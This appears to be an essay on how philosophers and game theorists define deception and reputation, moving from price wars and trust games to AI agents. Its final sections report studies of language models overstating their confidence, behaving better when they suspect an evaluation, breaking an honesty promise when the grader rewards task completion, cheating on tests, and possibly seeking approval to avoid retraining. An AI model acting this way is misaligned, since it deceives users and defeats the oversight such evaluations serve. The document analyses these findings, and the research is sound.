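On what Mahon treats as the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt is therefore not deception. In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also counted it as deception to keep someone in a false belief, make her lose a true one or prevent her from gaining one. In their view, a person can deceive merely by letting these things happen, and without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that hiding a news story from a reader leaves her ignorant of it, not mistaken.

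These definitions treat belief as all or nothing, but a rival assigns probabilities to an incumbent's type. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) covers this case by defining an action as deceptive if another available action would have led the observer to a belief closer to the truth. With two types, this means that the observer assigns less probability to the true type than she would have after the other action. With more types, her belief after the deceptive action must be a mixture of the belief she would have had after the other action and some belief that gives the true type zero probability.

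Sobel also requires the agent to have a model of how observers interpret its actions. Reinforcement learners that respond only to reputation labels have no such model, so they can exploit a partner without deceiving anyone in Sobel's sense.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions that lead others to faulty inferences, in order to exploit those errors. They conclude that an agent cannot deceive an observer who fully understands its strategy, because she makes no faulty inferences. Sobel disagrees because even an observer who reasons perfectly may lack information that the agent has.

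### The price war in the third-last town

In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the incumbent is strong. Early on, both types would fight an entrant, so rivals stay out, and a weak incumbent benefits without doing anything. The rivals' belief stays at 10%, so nobody is misled about the incumbent's type.

Under the traditional definition, this is not deception. Under Chisholm and Feehan's, it might be, because the incumbent lets its rivals remain unaware that it is weak. If a rival did enter early and the weak incumbent fought, the fight would be deceptive under Sobel's definition, because it would leave the rivals' belief that the incumbent is strong at 0.10, while sharing the market would have reduced it to zero, the correct value.

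In the third-last town, a rival does enter, and a weak incumbent fights with probability 1/3. If it fights, its reputation rises from 0.10 to 0.25, further from the truth. Fighting is deceptive by Sobel's definition, and it is also what he calls a bluff, because the incumbent would not have fought if rivals had known its type.

The bluff hurts the next rival. If the incumbent had shared the market, that rival would have entered and earned 0.5. After a fight, it stays out two times in three, and if it enters, the weak incumbent fights again one time in three. With Selten's payoffs for the incumbent, the rival's average earnings against a weak incumbent fall to about 0.06. Sobel calls such harm "damage" and keeps it separate from deception. He notes that the US Federal Trade Commission includes harm in its definition of deception, since its 1983 guidelines call a practice deceptive only if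 it materially affects consumers.

The traditional definition is harder to apply to this case. A rival that sees a 25% chance of a strong incumbent still thinks the incumbent is probably weak, which is true. A second fight raises the figure only to 50%. The rivals never believe the incumbent is strong, but the possibility is enough to keep some of them out.

One could instead define an action as deceptive if it moves observers further from the truth. The fight in the third-last town would then count as deception, but the early fights would not. Sobel considers this standard but prefers his own. If every action available to an agent moved observers further from the truth, she could not avoid deceiving them. Revealing part of the truth when one could easily reveal all of it would also not count as deception.

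### Why correct observers are not misled on average

A weak incumbent in the third-last town usually gives in, and its reputation then falls to zero. Its expected reputation after that round is therefore

1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.083,

slightly less than the 0.10 it started with. The table shows what happens to 100 incumbents.

| Type and action | Number of incumbents | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
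| Strong, fights | 10 | 0.25 |
| Weak, fights | 30 | 0.25 |
| Weak, shares | 60 | 0 |

The average reputation of all 100 is still 0.10. Rivals think each of the 40 incumbents that fought has a 25% chance of being strong, and 10 of the 40 are strong.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds in general. Whatever the truth is, the probability that a Bayesian observer assigns to it will on average be at least as high after she sees new evidence as before. The result follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability she first assigns to the true type, and q the probability she assigns to it after seeing an action. By Bayes' rule, the true type takes that action q/p times as often as she expects. Weighting each possible q by how often it really occurs gives an average of

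p + Var(q)/p,

where Var(q) is the variance of q as the observer sees it beforehand. A variance is never negative, so the average is never below p.

In the example, the true type is "weak" and p is 0.90. Rivals expect a 40% chance of a fight, which would lower their probability of "weak" to 0.75, and a 60% chance of sharing, which would raise it to 1. The variance of that probability is 0.015, so its average when the type is in fact weak is 0.90 + 0.015/0.90 = 0.917. This leaves 0.083 for "strong", as before.

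*Posterior Probabilities* (2020) proves the stronger result that someone who knows the truth always thinks the observer's belief is more likely to end up close to it than the observer does. An insider who knows that the incumbent is weak puts the chance that it will expose itself at two thirds, while the rivals put it at 60%.

A weak incumbent therefore can't expect to improve its reputation with rivals who understand its strategy. It still sometimes fights in the third-last town, because the expected gain from deterring the next rival equals the loss from the fight. Thirty weak incumbents come out of the round with a better reputation than they had, because rivals can't tell them from the ten strong ones. The rivals are deceived about these thirty, even though weak incumbents don't improve their reputation on average.

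### Observers with the wrong model

Francetich and Kreps's result applies only if the observer knows how often each type takes each action. In the three-round trust example, the naive observer's belief that a planner was reliable rose from 0.40 to 0.94 because the observer thought selfish planners returned money only 20% of the time, when they all did so in the first two rounds.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a formula for such a drift in a model of observers who do not fully trust their source. For each possible signal, the formula multiplies the observer's belief after seeing the signal by the signal's actual probability minus the probability she expects. The sum of these products is the average change in her belief. In the trust example, the naive observer expects a first return with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, but the return always occurs. It raises her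 belief to 0.77, while keeping the money would reduce her belief to zero. The drift is therefore 0.77 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.37, which is the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.77.

Such a mistake can persist because the observer's figures may be right on average. In an example from Ettinger and Jehiel, honest people like making eye contact, while manipulative people slightly dislike it and do it only when they have something to gain. Suppose 40% of people are honest, and manipulative people have something to gain, and so make eye contact, in 20% of their encounters. An observer who knows only this overall rate becomes 77% confident that someone who looks her in the eye is honest. But when manipulative people have something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so she should have stayed at 40%.

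Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to overlook how much a situation explains someone's behaviour. They also point out that it gives players a reason to build a reputation even in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the standard theory, players gain nothing from a reputation in such games because commitment has no value.

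*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested whether people exploit coarse reasoning of this kind. In each of 20 periods, a sender reported whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. A receiver guessed the number, then learned whether the report was true. The fifth period counted five times as much as the others. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver guessed badly, and receivers knew that these people lied about half the time.

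About 27% of senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders earned more than other human senders. In a sequential equilibrium, the tactic would be rarer and no more profitable than the alternatives people used. If a receiver assumes that human senders lie half the time in every period, each true report doubles the receiver's estimate of the odds that the sender is a computer. After four true reports, the estimated probability of a computer has risen from 20% to 80%, and the receiver thinks the fifth report is 90% likely to be true.

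Ettinger and Jehiel could explain most of their results by assuming that three quarters of participants reason coarsely. This assumption fitted less well when the game ended right after the important period. Only 5% of senders used the tactic in that version, although equilibrium theory predicts no change.

People may also be misled because they take words too literally. In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) discusses messages between opponents, which carry no information in equilibrium because anything useful to the receiver would hurt the sender. Yet before D-Day the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans concentrated too much of their defence on Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy.

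Crawford explains such successes by assuming that some people believe what they hear and others reason only a few steps further. If such people are common enough, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. Sophisticated receivers may be fooled too, even though they know how common each kind of sender is.

The table applies four standards to the cases so far.

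| Action | Causes a false belief | Moves belief away from the truth | Sobel's definition | Ettinger and Jehiel's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incumbent fights an early entrant (belief stays at 0.10) | no | no | yes | no |
| Weak incumbent fights in the third-last town (0.10 to 0.25) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Selfish planner gives money back twice to a naive observer (0.40 to 0.94) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

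### If everyone expects bluffing

Poker players expect each other to bluff, and few people think worse of them for it. One might defend the weak incumbent in the same way, since its rivals know that weak incumbents sometimes fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a related argument by Thomas Carson. In his example, two hardened negotiators routinely misstate the most they would pay, and each knows that the other knows this. Carson argues that neither guarantees the truth of "that is the highest I can go", so neither is lying.

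But Carson's argument is about lying, and a bluff can deceive without being a lie. Sobel contrasts bluffs with inflated letters of recommendation. If every writer exaggerates and every reader discounts the praise by the right amount, the letters are untrue but deceive nobody. Expecting bluffs doesn't help an observer in the same way unless she can tell which actions are bluffs. After a fight in the third-last town, rivals know that three out of four such fights come from weak incumbents, but they can't tell whether this one did.

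The "sensible knave" in David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) depends on this kind of uncertainty. He thinks honesty is a good general rule, so he follows it and takes advantage of the exceptions. He profits even if everyone knows that there are knaves, as long as people can't tell that he is one.

Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy such a person, but he replied that honest people value their peace of mind and recoil from treachery. He added that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputation completely. That last reply depends on the knave planning badly, so it has little force against a planner that calculates correctly when to stop.

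The argument from expected bluffing leads to the same conclusions as Ettinger and Jehiel's definition. The weak incumbent does not deceive, because its rivals understand its strategy, but the planner that exploits a naive observer does. The argument is more convincing as a claim about fairness. Poker players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, which may make a bluff acceptable even though it deceives. An investor who sends money to a trustee has usually not agreed to allow bluffing.

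### If the conduct matches the reputation

An agent may also behave exactly as its reputation suggests for as long as anyone deals with it. Immanuel Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who wouldn't know the difference. Fair prices are good for business, so his customers can't tell from them whether he acts on principle. Kant used the example to argue that an action can be right without having moral worth.

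The shopkeeper's customers expect fair prices and get them. If that is all he wants them to believe, the belief he causes is true, and he does not deceive them on the traditional definition. He would deceive them if he wanted them to think he would be fair even at a loss, and they came to believe it. They might then stop checking their bills. Chisholm and Feehan's definition includes unintentional deception, so under it he wouldn't need to want them to believe this.

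Under Sobel's definition, a shopkeeper who cares only about profit deceives customers who wonder whether he is principled each time he serves them honestly, because honest service hides his motive and cheating would reveal it. Unless he can reveal his motive some other way, he can avoid deceiving his customers only by cheating them. Calling an action deceptive in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. Sobel's model doesn't include this case, because it separates the message an observer sees from actions that affect her directly. In a trust game, however, giving money back is both a signal and a benefit to the person who receives it.

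Conduct is a defence against the charge of deception for the shopkeeper who never cheats, and for the weak incumbent as long as it would fight every entrant, but not for the planner that gives money back twice and keeps it the third time.

### If a type is only a way of behaving

If two shops fight every rival they meet, it may seem odd to say that only one is really the fighting type. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that many motives and character traits are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, not hidden causes of those actions. If types are tendencies of this kind, a shop that keeps up a reputation for fighting would seem to have no inner fact to misrepresent.

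But a tendency includes what someone would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, just as a glass can be brittle without ever breaking. Strong and weak incumbents both fight while enough towns remain to protect, but only the strong one fights in the last town. Hula and colleagues' guilty and pragmatic trustees may both return half of what they receive in an early round, but only the guilty one would do so in the last round. So even someone who equates type with behaviour can say that the pragmatic trustee misled an investor who took him for a guilty one.

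The incentive can also fail before the last round, for instance if nobody is watching or if a single opportunity is worth more than all future business. Crawford describes a 1985 model by Sobel in which friendly senders always tell the truth. Hostile senders also tell the truth until an opportunity to lie is important enough, and then they exploit their reputation by lying.

If type is only behaviour, two agents who would act alike in every possible situation have the same type, so neither can deceive anyone by passing for the other. If types are motives, an observer could still be wrong about such an agent's type, but the mistake would never lead her to a false prediction. Kant's shopkeeper differs from a principled one in behaviour as well as motive, because he would presumably raise his prices if fairness stopped being profitable. A customer who thinks he is principled may lose nothing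 for years, then be overcharged when he decides to close the shop and no longer needs her to come back.

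## What can an observer conclude from a clean record?

Suppose 100 trustees play a 60-round trust game, and all of them return a fair share in each of the first 50 rounds. Forty are reliable and will always share. The other 60 are selfish and will share until the last round, then keep everything. An observer who understands this can be sure that any of them will share in round 51. But the chance that a given trustee is reliable, and so will share in round 60, is still 40%, the same as before the game began.

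An observer can use a clean record to forecast what an agent will do while its incentives stay the same. But as long as all types behave the same way, she learns nothing about the agent's type from the record, however many rounds it covers.

### Reputations that wear away

An observer who waits for an imitator to slip may wait forever if she sees every action perfectly, because a single lapse would expose the imitator. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that noise changes this. In one of its examples, customers see whether a firm's results are good or bad but not how hard it worked. If the firm is strategic, customers eventually become practically certain that it is, in every equilibrium and for any discount factor.

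After a long run of good results, one bad result hardly changes customers' opinion, so the firm loses almost nothing by slacking once. This temptation recurs, and the small lapses add up to a visible difference from a committed firm's record. Cripps and colleagues also give a shorter argument for equilibria in which customers respond only to the firm's current reputation. If a strategic firm were certain to work hard in some round, its results in that round would look like a committed firm's. Customers would learn nothing about its type and would treat it the same way afterwards whatever the result, so it would have no reason to work hard. It must therefore slack with some probability in every round, and its results keep providing evidence of its type.

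The speed depends on how often it slacks. The table assumes that customers know this frequency, and that results are good two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort.

| Rounds in which a strategic firm slacks | Typical time to halve its odds of being committed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 rounds |
| 10% | 280 rounds |
| 1% | 28,000 rounds |

The eventual loss of reputation is compatible with the guarantee that a patient firm earns almost its Stackelberg payoff, because the guarantee applies to the discounted payoff from the first round onward. With a discount factor of 0.999, the rounds after 7,000 carry less than 0.1% of the total weight. A firm that slacks 1% of the time can keep its reputation through the rounds that determine nearly all of its payoff and lose it later.

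Later customers care about that period because, with this much noise, they end up buying the standard product from a firm that makes no effort. Cripps and colleagues note that customers may therefore have preferences about their place in the queue, and that an outsider often doesn't know how old a relationship is. A false reputation can last only if it is for conduct the firm would be willing to keep up even if everyone knew its type.

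### Short memories and changing types

These customers know every result since the beginning. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study newcomers who see only the last few rounds, so a player's misconduct eventually drops out of its record. In the trust games they consider, exploiting people is more profitable the more they trust. In equilibrium, according to Wolitzky, newcomers' trust depends only on how long ago the player last exploited someone, and it grows gradually as that time passes. Once the visible record is clean, a strategic player always exploits the next newcomer. Trust then collapses and the cycle starts again.

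Suppose 10 out of 100 sellers are honest, the other 90 are strategic, and buyers see the last nine rounds. If each strategic seller cheats as soon as its record is clean, it has a clean record in one round out of ten. At a typical moment, 10 honest sellers and 9 strategic ones have clean records. A clean record therefore raises the chance that a seller is honest from 10% to 53%, but all nine strategic sellers with clean records are about to cheat. In the actual equilibrium, a strategic seller may also cheat earlier, so fewer of them reach a clean record.

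Here an observer cannot even predict the seller's conduct from its past conduct, because a clean record changes the seller's incentives. Buyers who can see an old offence are in some ways better off. They know that the seller is strategic but also that it gains from letting trust grow, so they can trust it to a limited extent. Liu and Skrzypacz describe these buyers as riding a "reputation bubble" at the expense of later buyers who no longer see the offence.

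Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if new uncertainty about the player's type keeps arising. In Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, it arises because there is a small chance in every round that the firm's type is drawn afresh. However bad a firm's record is, a committed firm may just have replaced it. Wolitzky explains that the firm is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff at every point in the game, not only at the start. This minimum is the payoff it would be guaranteed if its initial reputation equaled the original prior times the chance of a change.

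If the prior is 1% and the chance of a change is one in a thousand, that figure is one in 100,000. When customers can see effort, there are then at most 16 rounds of doubt, compared with 6 if types never change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the product firm is guaranteed a payoff of about 1.70 at any time, compared with 1.88 at the start of a game in which types never change.

Changing types preserve the incentive to build a reputation but make old evidence less useful. Suppose a firm's type has a 1% chance of being replaced each round, and 10% of new types are committed. A firm that was certainly committed 69 rounds ago then has only a 55% chance of being committed now.

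### A new model behind the same name, or a new name for the same agent

An AI agent can change in this way without any outward sign. An agent that offers to summarise contracts may run on one model this week and a cheaper one the next. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) calls this "drift" and argues that current protocols for connecting agents cannot reveal it, because they only list whether an agent has a skill. They have no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when that evidence expires.

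If claims are free and nobody checks them, good and bad providers advertise the same skills. Clients then trust all of them at the same average level, and reliable providers earn nothing extra. Mittal shows that honest advertising can be an equilibrium if a provider loses more by keeping up a false claim than it gains from the claim. Clients could increase that loss by setting tasks whose answers they already know, or by relying on outside testers who publish reproducible results. If a provider changed its model, the earlier evidence would no longer apply and the provider would need to be tested again.

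The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that agents keep their identities long enough to build up a history. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent attracts more business when its ratings are better and when more past transactions support them. The agent can serve clients honestly, or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position, possibly under a new name.

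Suppose an established agent handles 100 per round, earns 10% of that if it is honest, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Staying honest is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Stealing 80% of one round's money would earn 80, so the agent would stay honest if it could never return after stealing. If it could regain its position after five rounds without business, stealing would be worth 80 + 0.9⁶ × 100 = 133. Rebuilding would have to take at least 15 rounds to deter theft.

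A good reputation therefore gives the agent more reason to stay honest but also more to gain by cheating. If clients entrust it with twice as much, the amounts it can lose and steal both double. Clients can change the balance by requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example, with a deposit of 60, a rebuilding time of two rounds would be enough. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues warn that this can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

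A long clean record can reassure a client even if it reveals nothing about the agent's motives, because the agent would lose something valuable by abandoning it. A short clean record is much less reassuring, because the agent has less to lose and may already have abandoned a worse record.

### Failures that never enter the record

A record can also look clean because nobody detected the failures. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), *Dynamic Persuasion*, a seller of used phones has a public honesty score. The score rises when it admits that a phone is faulty and falls when a buyer catches it in a lie. Undetected lies leave the score unchanged. If the seller lies about a share u of its faulty phones and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles around

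(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

A seller that lies about half its faulty phones scores 83% if buyers detect one lie in five, and 95% if they detect one in twenty.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the score at face value, so the seller can gain by managing it. If buyers know the detection rate and correct for it, this gain disappears, and the seller does best by always telling the truth or always lying. When the score moves slowly, the seller also cannot profit from alternately building trust and exploiting it. This differs from Liu and Skrzypacz's result because the buyers here respond mechanically to a score, and the seller can switch between honesty and lying at no cost. In simulations, however, the seller did profit from such cycles when demand was seasonal.

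An agent may be able to choose which of its failures people see. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task. The user either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She is unsure how honest or capable the agent is, and she learns how well it does a task only if she delegates it.

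In the two-round version, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so a strategic agent could exaggerate without looking dishonest. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee always exaggerates. Under some conditions, an agent may instead understate its confidence. If it expects to fail, being turned down keeps the failure out of its record. Understatement can happen only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

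Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reports destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even a user who fully understands the agent's strategy can't recover. If all agents reported this way, delegating would be worthwhile only if more than 64% of them were highly able.

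### Telling motives apart

To learn about motives, an observer needs a situation in which a good type and an imitator would act differently. The last round is such a situation, and some language models do defect only then, but the information comes too late to use. Hiding the end date gives the imitator a reason to keep behaving well, which protects the observer but leaves her just as uncertain about the agent's type. She would learn more by letting the agent falsely believe that a round is the last, or that nobody is watching, and observing what it does.

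Such a test works only if the agent has very little suspicion that it is being watched. Suppose keeping the money would earn it 2 more now, but its reputation is worth 100 in later rounds. If it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the observer is still watching, it will return the money. The more valuable the reputation, the less suspicion it takes to spoil the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of transcripts from automated audits.

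High stakes can also separate the types. An agent whose reputation is worth 100 will refuse a bribe of 10 whatever its motives, so its refusal shows only that it values its reputation at more than 10. A bribe of 200 would be informative, but such large bribes are rare. If one is offered in 1% of rounds, there is a 60% chance that a 50-round record doesn't include any. An agent may be waiting for such an offer, like the hostile senders in Sobel's 1985 model. An observer could stage one, but this is expensive if the money is real, and the agent may suspect a test if it isn't.

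A third approach is to compare how an agent acts when it believes different things about who is judging it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple version with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one test environment, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative. cheema argues that Anthropic should report such comparisons, because knowing how often a model suspects a test doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

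Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. When the intended and rewarded behaviour are the same, an observer can't tell which the model is pursuing. They changed models' beliefs through training because a model may not believe a statement in its prompt, or the statement may make it suspicious.

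Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models tended to attribute the same preference to everyone else. To check the method, they also trained models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

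They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
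| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested both versions only when the models believed that the grader rewards honesty would have judged the later one more trustworthy, since it broke its promise less often. But its better record depended on its belief about what would be rewarded. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, and the trained version shifted by 86.

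These results cover mainly programming tasks, and the o3 versions are not the model OpenAI released. Both copies of the early version also broke the promise less often than before, perhaps because the documents mention honesty so much. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The method also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. It is building a reputation in the game theorists' sense only in the second case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to convince the model that the grader's approval could no longer affect that other goal, and a model with such a goal has strong reason to doubt this.
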